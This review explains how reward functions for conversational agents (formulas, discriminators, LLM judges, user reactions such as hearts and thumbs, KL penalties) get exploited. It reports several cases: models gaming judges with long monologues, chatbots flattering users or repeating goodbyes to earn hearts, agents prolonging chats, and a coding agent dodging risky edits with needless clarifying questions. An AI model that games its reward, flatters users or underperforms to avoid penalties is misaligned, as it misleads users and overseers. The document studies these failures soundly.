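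The stronger protection was that training changed only the agents' choice of which fact to use next. The part of the model that wrote the sentence stayed fixed, because earlier work on negotiation had suggested that training it on a reward damages the language. An agent can still mention skiing at a poor moment, but training can't teach it to produce strings of question words.

Crowdworkers compared 100 pairs of simulated conversations for each rival system and preferred this one overall. The rivals included a version of the 2016 method rebuilt on a stronger base model. Bao and colleagues found that version's replies repetitive and poorly written. As in 2016, the judges read transcripts of agents talking to each other and did not chat with the agents themselves.

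In *Learning as Conversation*, Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022) trained a teacher agent to explain a passage that its student, a frozen model, could not see. The teacher's coverage reward for each turn was the increase in word overlap between the passage and the conversation so far, so repeating information earned none. A second reward, for coherence, came from a classifier trained to distinguish the real next reply in a human conversation from later replies. The full reward weighted coverage at 0.7 and coherence at 0.3.

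This study gives the clearest evidence on mixing, because Cai and colleagues also trained teachers on each reward alone. Twenty-four people then talked to the teachers. Afterwards they saw sentences from the passage, each with an important name or term removed, and said whether the conversation allowed them to fill the gap. These are the results for news articles:

| Teacher's training | Classifier's coherence score | Coherence rated by people (1 to 3) | Gaps filled | Overall rating (0 to 3) |
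|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.521 | 2.28 | 28.1% | 1.87 |
| Coverage only | 0.253 | 2.14 | 58.6% | 2.37 |
| Coherence only | 0.845 | 2.40 | 40.2% | 1.93 |
| Both | 0.604 | 2.57 | 52.5% | 2.53 |

The teacher trained only with the coverage reward copied from the passage and ignored its student. When a user asked what Concorde was famous for, it gave the dates when the aircraft had flown. The teacher trained only with the coherence reward addressed the question but garbled the facts, answering that Concorde was famous "for the speed of sound at Mach 2.04." The teacher trained with both rewards answered that the plane could fly at more than twice the speed of sound.

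The teacher trained only on coherence got by far the highest coherence score from the classifier, but people found the mixed-reward teacher more coherent. The same happened with abstracts of research papers, though not with Wikipedia passages. In two of the three cases, pushing the classifier's score higher made the conversation less coherent to people, and the coverage reward in the mixture limited this by keeping the teacher close to the source.

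The two rewards conflict here because copying the passage raises coverage but usually fails to answer the user, while a fluent but inaccurate answer tends to share fewer words with the passage.

The overall ratings are weaker evidence. The mixed-reward teacher scored highest on all three kinds of text, but on Wikipedia passages it beat the coherence-only teacher by just 2.37 to 2.34. Raters followed a scoring guide that deducted points for being uninformative or incoherent, which favours a teacher trained to be both informative and coherent. The average correlation between raters' scores was also only 0.16, partly because each rater had held a different conversation.

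The gap-filling test is closer to the purpose of the system, and copying worked best on it. Users of the coverage-only teacher, which ignored their questions, filled 58.6 percent of the gaps in sentences from the news articles, more than users of any other teacher.

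## Rewards given by language-model judges

A question count or a coverage score measures one feature of a conversation, so a designer who cares about ten qualities has to find ten features to measure. Many designers now have a language model read the conversation and score it. The judge model can follow instructions in ordinary words, including ones that would be very hard to write as a formula, such as checking whether a line contradicts anything the speaker said earlier.

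### A classifier that looks for machines

A trained classifier was the first step away from formulas. Li and colleagues had conceded in 2016 that a hand-written reward could not cover everything that makes a conversation good. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), Li, Monroe and colleagues replaced the three qualities with a single test of whether a reply could pass for human. They trained a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell human replies from the agent's. If x is the context and y is the agent's reply, the reward is Q₊(x, y), the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote y. The policy gradient used this probability as the return. The agent replied to lines from film subtitles, not to a simulated partner, and the discriminator kept learning as the agent changed.

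With this reward alone, training broke down after a few hours. Once the agent's replies got slightly worse, the discriminator recognised nearly all of them as machine-written, so every reply scored badly and the agent could not learn which ones were better. The researchers fixed this by alternating the reward with ordinary imitation of human replies. Crowdworkers then preferred the new agent's single replies to those of the re-ranked model by 62 percent to 18, a much wider margin than the 2016 agents' 40 to 36.

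However, a discriminator can be wrong about what sounds human. Li and colleagues trained a separate discriminator to test their models. It classified as human 37 percent of replies drawn at random from the imitation model's probabilities and 10 percent of replies from the best trained agent. Some of the random replies were gibberish, such as "objects pick objects up objects objects". Rewarding an agent with such a discriminator could therefore teach it to produce gibberish, although the paper doesn't report that this happened.

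A recent system did exploit its discriminator. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to play the user, with another language model as the assistant. A much smaller discriminator judged whether a real person had written the user's messages. In early experiments, the simulated user reached the maximum score within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages (the paper doesn't report how much longer) and taking fewer turns. The researchers then retrained the discriminator every 25 steps.

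### From a verdict to a number

Gul and colleagues used a classifier for naturalness because they doubted that a prompt could list everything that makes real users sound real. They used a judge model for other qualities. A judge's prompt specifies what the judge will read, the question it must answer and the answers it may give, and a program converts the answer into a reward.

The simplest conversion counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0, then averages over the turns. Other judges use a scale. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, also trained a model to play the user. They showed a judge the real person's reply and the model's, and asked which one the person had written. A score s of 1 meant clearly the person's own reply and 7 clearly the model's. The reward was

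r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, which means the judge can't tell which reply is more human, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The researchers added this cap because in early runs the judge rated some of the model's replies as more human than the human's, which they took as a sign of reward hacking. They don't say how often this happened. In this training, the model only continued recorded conversations and had no live partner.

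A designer who uses several scores still has to combine them. For a whole conversation, Gul and colleagues used

r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats one of its own turns word for word or starts talking like the assistant, and 1 otherwise. A quality of 0 cancels all the other terms, unlike a zero in the 2016 weighted sum. The termination term rewards the simulated user for ending the conversation once it has covered its task, and penalises it for leaving early.

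The coverage reward is a modern version of the reward for informative turns. A language-model judge checks what share of the task's details the simulated user has mentioned. The user could get the maximum score by pasting all its instructions into the first message, so the researchers gave it only a summary of the task and had the judge check its messages against a more detailed version.

### Looking ahead by simulation

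The 2016 reward treated a turn as forward-looking if eight dull phrases were unlikely to follow it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulated what would follow and scored the result. Let h be the conversation so far, m the agent's reply, g the user's goal and f a simulated continuation. The reward for the reply is the average score of the conversations it leads to:

MR(m | h, g) = E_f [ R*(h, m, f | g) ]

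The score of a whole conversation t has three parts:

R*(t | g) ≈ S(t, g) − min(λ · tokens(t), 1) + J(t)

S scores the finished document, program or answer against a reference. The middle term penalises length, up to a maximum of 1, and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. J is a judge model's score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as interactivity. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to play a user with a goal in mind. To save computation, they simulated only a few turns ahead and found that two gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

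In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete program that guesses at several settings, and another asks the user which settings to use. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the program higher. A test of immediate success gives both replies zero, since the program is wrong and the question contains no code. The look-ahead reward is higher for the question, because the simulated user's answer leads to a correct program.

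When simulated users wanted help with a document, training doubled the judge's interactivity score from 46 to 92 out of 100, but overlap with the target document, a measure of quality, rose only from 32.2 to 36.8. The training also helped real people. In a study where 201 crowdworkers wrote documents with one of three assistants, satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4 percent less time.

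The training also made the assistant ask more needless questions. Wu and colleagues took a version trained on coding tasks and tested it on both ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent before training, and on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. Useful requests for clarification increased more than needless ones, so the needless ones are a side effect of a real improvement. In the writing study, one participant complained that the assistant had asked for information they had already given.

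### Consistency with a persona

The 2016 coherence term missed contradictions between distant turns, but a judge can catch them. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, defined a score for consistency with earlier lines. If a speaker's lines are r₁ … r_T, and J is 1 when the judge finds two texts consistent and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

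C_line = (1/(T − 1)) · Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

where t runs from 2 to T and i over the lines before t. Because of the minimum, a line that contradicts any earlier one earns nothing. The score doesn't penalise repetition, though. In the 2016 loop about names and ages, both speakers would get full marks, since saying "Daniel" again contradicts nothing.

The researchers didn't train on this score. Most models already did well on it, and for two of them it rose in longer conversations even as they strayed from their assigned character. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that lines that are out of character tend to agree with one another. They trained instead on consistency with the written persona P:

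C_persona = (1/T) · Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

The trained model had 8 billion parameters and played a chat partner, a student or a therapy patient. It talked with a fixed language model, and a model with 70 billion parameters was the judge. The table gives the average persona score.

| Role | Original model | Imitation training only | With the judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
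| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the chat partner's gain, but the reward made a large difference for the student and the patient. These figures use the same measure as the training, so they show mainly that the model learned to satisfy that measure. However, the researchers say that human ratings of a small sample support the improvement.

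The judge also made mistakes. It was prompted to answer YES if a line contradicted the persona. In one printed conversation, it described a student's question as suited to the student's learning style but still answered YES. The conversation's score of 0.8 for five lines implies that the program counted this as a contradiction. The student's next line went on to include the teacher's answer, and the judge accepted it. These errors occurred in conversations generated before training, and the paper doesn't report whether the trained model exploited them.

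A high consistency score may not be what a designer wants, either, because a patient who never improves is perfectly consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise reasonable changes of mind. Another judge gave the trained patients only 35 percent for informativeness and 40 percent for adapting to the conversation, but training may not have caused these low scores, since there are no matching scores for the original model.

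### Training against a small judge

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, provide the clearest measurement of a language model exploiting a judge. They trained a model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The model had no partner and only added single replies to conversations that people had written. The judge compared each reply with the real one and gave it two scores from 0 to 1, one for similar meaning and one for completeness, which meant including all the relevant information in the real reply. The trained model and the judge both started as the same 3-billion-parameter model.

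The researchers trained one version to reply directly and another to write out its reasoning first. They also measured the probability each model assigned to the real human replies, and had two people compare 100 of its replies with the real ones.

| Training | Judge's reward (maximum 2) | Average log-probability of real replies | Model's reply preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | −3.56 | 36.5% |
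| Judge, direct reply | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, reasoning first | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of people | not used | −1.72 | 47.25% |

The judge's reward rose throughout training, while the share of comparisons the replies won fell from more than a third to zero. Reasoning before replying increased the model's reward and made its replies less like what people say.

Gandhi and colleagues also list the tactics they saw but didn't count them. The models wrote long monologues, kept reaffirming details of the conversation, asked needless clarifying questions and copied recent turns word for word. Some replies offered several possible lines in parentheses.

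The scoring instructions partly explain this. As described, the completeness criterion rewards a reply for containing what the person said and deducts nothing for anything else it contains. A monologue is more likely than a short reply to include the right content somewhere, and a list of alternatives in parentheses covers several possibilities even more plainly. Even a judge that applied this criterion perfectly would have encouraged longer replies.

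The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model found new exploits, which the paper doesn't describe. They report that all the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, but give no figures. Cost and usage limits kept them from training against it. The comparison shows that a stronger judge is harder to fool with tricks learned against a weaker one, but a model trained against the stronger judge might have found other tricks that work on it.

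The small judge had passed some checks before training. On 50 samples rated by people, Claude's scores for intention and style correlated only weakly with the human ratings, so the researchers dropped those criteria. They kept similarity and completeness, which had correlations above 0.5, and the small judge agreed reasonably well with Claude on both. But training then produced replies that were probably unlike those samples, so the earlier agreement didn't show much about how the judge would score them.

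A similarity reward doesn't have to fail this badly. Wang and colleagues trained one of their comparison models on a similar score, but told the judge to penalise material that wasn't in the real reply. In a test with 360 participants, people took this model's reply for the real person's 50 percent of the time in chats and 52 percent in forum discussions. The model was also larger and the data were different, so the penalty may not fully explain the result.

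People chose the reply from the model trained with the capped reward 57 percent of the time in chats and 50 percent of the time on the forum. A perfect imitation would be chosen half the time. By the reasoning behind the cap, a higher rate could mean the model had learned what people expect a user to sound like.

### Rewarding the wish to continue

The simulated user can also supply the reward itself. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, trained a model on conversations between players and characters in an online game. It learned to begin each turn with a marker showing whether the user would continue or leave. They then froze this model and used it as the agent's partner. If P is the probability it gives to leaving, the agent's immediate reward is

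r = 1 − min(2αP, 1)

The factor α starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 every ten training steps, so the simulated user gradually becomes less patient. A reply that gives the user a 20 percent chance of leaving earns 0.6 at the start and 0.52 after 100 steps. To encourage the agent to think ahead, the program also simulates several continuations and adds their average final reward, weighted 0.7, to the immediate reward, weighted 0.3.

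The paper warns that agents may prolong a conversation without improving it, through "meaningless repetitive queries, forced conversation retention, or directive responses". It doesn't measure how often its own agents used these tactics. Making the user less patient doesn't rule them out, because any tactic that makes the user less likely to leave still earns more reward.

The human test gives some reason for concern. Five experts each held 20 conversations with every model, without knowing which model they were talking to. Conversations averaged 4.53 exchanges before reinforcement learning and 4.95 after it, but the experts' engagingness rating went from 2.79 to 2.77 out of 4. GPT-5 rated engagingness in simulated conversations at 3.70 before and 3.82 after.

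Peng and colleagues report that the average human score rose from 3.24 to 3.36, but that average includes the length of the conversation. Without length, the average of the four ratings rose from 2.92 to 2.97. The agent kept people talking slightly longer without engaging them more. This is a milder version of what happened with the agent that repeated one question. The reward also counts it as a failure when people leave because they got what they wanted.

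*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) argues that an agent can also learn to win the approval of an overly agreeable simulated user without completing the task. Abdulhai and colleagues say that a student model in earlier work was so easily persuaded to change its learning style that the teacher model could earn its reward by making the student easier to teach.

### The judge's own preferences

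A judge can detect things that the older formulas missed, such as a contradiction between turns that are far apart. The designer must still decide what to reward, such as interactivity for *CollabLLM* or completeness for the dialogue predictor, and each of these choices left something out. The judge's own preferences also affect the reward, and the designer may not know about them.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine judges for three such preferences. The researchers selected 50 samples where length might mislead a judge, 50 where formatting might, and 50 where a confident, professional tone might. Each judge had to pick the better response, first without a rubric (a written list of criteria) and then with one. The table shows how often five of the judges were right.

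| Judge | Length, without → with rubric | Formatting, without → with rubric | Tone, without → with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 → 0.66 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.28 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.46 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.94 |
| RM-R1 | 0.58 → 0.78 | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.66 |

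The nine judges' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a rubric and from 0.64 to 0.84 with one. Rubrics helped every judge with every type of sample, but the best judge still chose wrongly about one time in six. The test involved no dialogue partner and no training, so it measured bias rather than exploitation. The researchers picked samples likely to cause errors, so the judges would presumably do better on ordinary ones. But an agent in training is also likely to find the cases that cause errors, because a worse response can earn more reward there.

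Whole conversations are harder to judge than single responses. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding assistants in conversation, compared a judge's ratings of 360 dialogues with human ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence, which depends on the logic of the entire dialogue. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' scores for recorded spoken conversations correlated only moderately with human ratings. When judges compared two conversations, long transcripts caused difficulty, and the order in which the conversations appeared affected the choice.

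When a language model acts as the judge, part of the mismatch between the reward and good conversation lies in the model's preferences, where it is harder to inspect. With the 2016 formula, a designer could work out on paper that an irrelevant remark about the moon might outscore a sensible answer. Nobody can do that calculation for a judge with billions of parameters, so the designer has to search for replies that score too well or wait for them to appear during training.

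## Rewards taken from people's reactions

In 2016, Li and colleagues wrote that their agents should ideally receive rewards from people instead of a formula. Researchers and companies have since trained agents with rewards based on laughter, thumbs-up buttons, heart emojis and the length of people's conversations. These agents learned from records of real conversations or from live users instead of self-play, so an unrealistic simulated partner can't explain their failures.

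### Rewards that depend on the person

For their 2019 experiment, Jaques and colleagues separated rewards that an agent can earn through its own words from rewards that depend on the person's response. An agent can ask a question whatever the person says, and their agent Batch Q asked one in every turn. A reward for the person's laughter should be harder to exploit, because the agent can't produce that laughter itself.

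The researchers computed these rewards from their logged chats. For sentiment, they ran the person's reply through DeepMoji, a model that predicts emojis. They gave a separate reward if the happiest point of the conversation came after the unhappiest. They also counted the words the person typed and how often the person wrote "ha" (presumably as a separate word, not as part of a word like "what").

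The reward for conversation length was less straightforward. In a conversation of N utterances, utterance n earned

r = γ^(N−n) · N

With the paper's discount factor of 0.5, the ninth utterance of a ten-utterance chat gets a reward of 5 and the fifth gets about 0.3, so most of the reward goes to what the agent said just before the person left.

### One reaction at a time

Jaques and colleagues trained a separate agent on each reward, all with a KL penalty. A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used a different starting model and about three times as many logged exchanges. The researchers first computed 30 possible rewards for replies that users had voted up or down, then kept eight. They dropped conversation length because it was no greater for the replies users had voted up.

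Crowdworkers chatted with the agents and gave each one five ratings from 1 to 7. There were 80 raters in 2020. The table shows the quality rating and the total of all five.

| What the reward measured | Quality, 2019 | Total, 2019 | Quality, 2020 | Total, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's sentiment | 2.47 | 15.40 | 2.60 | 14.40 |
| Person's laughter | 1.96 | 12.98 | 2.53 | 14.28 |
| Words the person typed | 2.11 | 13.70 | not tested | not tested |
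| Conversation length | 2.20 | 13.57 | not tested | not tested |
| Person's up and down votes | 2.14 | 13.00 | 2.53 | 14.53 |
| Agent's questions | 2.29 | 14.71 | 2.43 | 14.05 |
| Agent's sentiment | not tested | not tested | 1.90 | 12.05 |
| Agent's lack of repetition | not tested | not tested | 2.48 | 15.48 |
| Nothing (untuned model) | 3.11 | 18.59 | 2.65 | 16.03 |

The agent trained on the person's sentiment had the best ratings in 2019. In 2020 it again rated highest on quality, but the agent trained to avoid repetition had the highest total, and the researchers called that agent the best overall. Each quality rating has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so much of this ranking could be chance.

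People rarely voted even though the researchers had asked them to use the buttons, and in 2019 the researchers concluded that there were too few votes to learn from. With more data in 2020, the agent trained on votes did about as well as most of the other agents, but it still didn't attract more votes than they did.

Rewards did not work better when they depended on the person's reactions. The question reward, which the agent controls entirely, came second in 2019, once the KL penalty kept the agent from producing Batch Q's broken sentences. The reward for avoiding repetition, which the agent also controls entirely, had the highest total in 2020.

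The last row matters most, because none of the rewards produced an agent that people rated above the untuned model. In a 2019 footnote, the researchers said that training had not improved quality. A year later they published the untuned model's scores, which were better than those of the tuned agents.

### More reward, lower ratings

Agents trained on a mixture of rewards showed the same problem more clearly. In 2020, Jaques and colleagues combined people's positive reactions into a single score and measured it in new conversations. The agent that drew the most positive reactions scored 0.25 standard deviations above the average, while the untuned model scored 0.04 below it. Yet people rated that agent lower than the untuned model, both for quality (1.98 against 2.65) and in total (11.30 against 16.03). The difference in totals is larger than the margins of error.

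The 2019 evidence was weaker but supported the same conclusion. Across each agent's ten best conversations, the agent that received the most reward had a quality rating of 2.38, while a close variant had 2.60. Jaques and colleagues concluded that maximising these rewards "is not a perfect proxy for human judgments of quality".

People's reactions to cheerful language may explain part of the difference, since people presumably return a kind remark out of politeness, whether or not they are enjoying the chat. Agents trained on people's reactions became more polite, supportive and cheerful. In one printed chat, a user greets an agent, and it replies that it is happy they're not alone. The reply has nothing to do with the greeting, but the user thanks the agent for being nice, which counts as positive sentiment. The agent trained to make people laugh became the most supportive and cheerful. In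 2020, the agent rewarded for its own cheerfulness drew more positive reactions than any other single-reward agent but had the lowest total rating.

The reward may be only partly responsible for the lower ratings. Diversity ratings fell the most, from 4.05 for the untuned model to 2.30 for the agent with the most positive reactions. The tuned agents repeated themselves more, even though penalties for repetition made up 30 percent of the mixture's weight. The researchers suspect that a small, fixed log led the agents to copy a narrow range of conversations that had scored well.

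### Keeping people in the conversation

A company with a popular chatbot has far more data. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked on an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. In training, the last reply or last few replies before the user left counted as failures and the earlier ones as successes, which is roughly the opposite of the 2019 length reward.

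The chatbot generated several replies at each turn and sent the one that scored highest on this reward, with no further training on it. In live tests, conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and the share of users who returned to the app rose by more than 30 percent. Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the goal, so these results don't show whether the conversations were better. The higher return rate is some evidence that people weren't staying only to see what an odd chatbot would do next.

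People also keep talking when something annoys them. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several reactions using 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a public chatbot built by Meta. The researchers trained a classifier to predict each reaction, then used it to choose among 20 possible replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model labelled the undesirable ones. The win margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

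| Reaction used to choose replies | Win margin | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The person replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The person wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The person wrote a joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that people were likely to answer produced the most controversial replies and did not improve quality. Pang and colleagues suggest that these replies may provoke the user into responding once more. Long answers were a better sign of quality, although some users presumably wrote at length because they were angry. Choosing replies likely to get joyful reactions improved quality and halved the share of controversial replies. This partly supports the 2019 finding about sentiment, though here the classifier only chose among replies that the chatbot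 was already likely to give.

In the chat logs examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This is only a correlation, but a reward model trained on conversation length would learn from correlations like it.

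Whether continued use is worth rewarding depends on what the chatbot is for. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a mental-health chatbot trained partly on the predicted chance that a user will return. People have to come back to benefit from treatment, and heavier users of this chatbot improved more on a depression questionnaire. Its designers still added signals about users' welfare to limit how the chatbot could raise the return rate.

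### Hearts and goodbyes

The most detailed account of an exploit learned from people's reactions comes from work on Meta's chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply to mark it with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts because they were clearly positive and correlated with continued use. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies marked with a heart was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week.

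Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 percent of messages, so the researchers collected a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10 percent. They used these examples to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chat model, each with a weight of 0.7 on a reward for helpfulness and 0.3 on one for safety, and varied only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

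| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28 percent increase means about 280 more per million replies. The helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety violations increased by about the same amount in both tuned versions. A reward model computed the helpfulness score, so the decline doesn't directly show that users found the chatbot less useful.

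Both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward. When a user greeted the moderately tuned version, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The researchers saw repeated goodbyes only in the most heavily tuned version, which said goodbye when a user typed gibberish and kept saying it as the user sent more messages. This resembles the "See you later" loop of 2016, except that one of the speakers was a person.

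People often give a heart as they close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The heart may be thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model credits the farewell. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a reaction at the end of a long exchange may reflect earlier turns.

Farewells probably account for little of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" draw twice as many hearts as other messages, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would add only about 2 percent to the total. Farewells without the word "bye" would add a little more. The most visible change was a warmer, bubblier tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some users may have preferred that tone. The reward model distinguished poorly between accurate and inaccurate answers, so the hearts are not evidence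 that the answers improved.

Rewards for questions or replies tend to produce agents that prolong conversations. The word-level agent that repeated its question had the longest chats in its experiment, and choosing replies that people would answer made BlenderBot more provocative. The heart reward had the opposite effect. What an agent learns depends partly on when people tend to give the signal. They answer questions in the middle of a conversation and give hearts at the end.

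This problem arose without self-play or a simulated user, and the reward model was not badly inaccurate. Its scores had closely tracked hearts in earlier live tests, and the tuned versions did receive more hearts from real people. Predicting hearts more accurately would not have solved the problem, because a heart is only a proxy for a good conversation, and people can react sincerely to a reply that has made the conversation worse.

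### Approval in released products

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting this behaviour. It also believes that the ratings probably made the behaviour worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

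A small live test before the launch did not reveal the problem, because users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Since the update combined several changes, the case doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how Meta trained social chatbots, gives people's reactions a smaller role. The main reward comes from a model of human preferences, trained on data that the designers can check and select. Predictions of users' behaviour are only secondary rewards because these signals remain noisy even after heavy filtering.

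Coding assistants can also learn to avoid bad reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes an agent that the company Cursor retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made to a user's code. The agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward.

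Jackson and colleagues argue that exploitation is harder to hide from real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice it. They also argue that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. The clarifying questions show how much the second argument depends on the reward being right, though real use did help the team find the fault in a working product.

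A model trained on live conversations, unlike one trained on a fixed set of prompts, could also raise its score by leading users towards requests it handles well, without getting better at any of them. This is possible because, as *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out, people change what they ask in response to earlier answers.

### Learning from what people write

A heart or a thumb gives a single verdict on an entire reply, but people often explain in their next message what was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a way to learn from that explanation without turning it into a score for the whole reply. If x is the conversation so far, y is the model's reply and o is the person's next message, each word yᵢ of the reply receives the value

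Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The first term is the word's log-probability when the model is also given the person's next message, and the second is its log-probability without that message. Training reinforces words that the next message makes more probable and discourages those it makes less probable.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. When the model is given the complaint, it should assign the added words a lower probability while "yes" remains a good answer, so the training can correct part of the reply and keep the rest. The method still relies on the person's judgement, so a user who objects to an accurate but unwelcome answer could teach the model to stop giving it.

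## Limiting exploitation during training

Designers can limit how much an agent exploits a flawed reward. Some methods keep the agent's language close to human text, and others change the reward when unwanted behavior appears.

### The KL penalty

The most common remedy charges the agent for moving away from a frozen model of human text, usually the model it started from. Jaques and colleagues trained their 2019 agents to maximise

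L = E[r]/c − KL(π‖p)

E[r] is the average reward that the policy π earns, p is the frozen model, and c is a constant. A larger c makes the reward count for less. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible reply y:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/p(y))

The KL divergence between the policy and the frozen model is zero when both give every reply the same probability, and large when the policy often gives replies that the frozen model would almost never produce.

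The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Writing both terms as one sum gives

L = Σ π(y) · [r(y)/c + log p(y) − log π(y)]

Now let π*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/c) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first two terms in the brackets equal log π*(y) + log Z, so

L = log Z − KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero when π equals π*, so L is highest there. Under the best policy, each reply's probability is therefore its probability under the frozen model multiplied by exp(r/c), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

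Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret training with a KL penalty as updating a belief, with the frozen model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also explain that agents trained without the penalty become repetitive because giving all the probability to the single best-scoring reply maximizes expected reward. Even a perfect reward would have this effect, so repetition alone doesn't prove that the reward was wrong.

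Here is an invented example with three possible replies. The last two columns give each reply's relative probability under the best policy, p · exp(r/c).

| Reply | p | r | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Degenerate | 0.000001 | 5 | 0.00015 | 0.022 |
| Stock compliment | 0.001 | 3 | 0.020 | 0.40 |

With c at 1, the normal reply is still about 67 times as likely as the degenerate one, even though it earns no reward. Lowering c to 0.5 makes the degenerate reply about twice as likely as the normal one. The two are equally likely when c is about 0.54, so a modest change in c can determine whether the agent talks nonsense. The number of bad replies also matters. If a hundred different garbled replies each had the same p and r as the degenerate one, together they would be more likely than the normal reply even with c at 1.

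Another weakness is that the penalty does little against exploits in ordinary English, such as the compliment, although it is strong against exploits that people would almost never write. The compliment is only slightly rarer than the normal reply in human text, and with c at 1 it is already twice as likely as the normal reply.

In the 2019 experiment, crowdworkers also gave higher ratings to agents trained with the penalty. On five seven-point scales, the three types trained with it received totals of 13.98 to 14.67, while the three trained without it received 10.58 to 11.91. The agent with the lowest total instead used the frozen model to propose candidate words, then picked the one with the highest estimated future reward. Jaques and colleagues explain that the agent had learned its estimates without a penalty, so they were unrealistic for normal language. Restricting the choice of words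 at the end did not correct the estimates.

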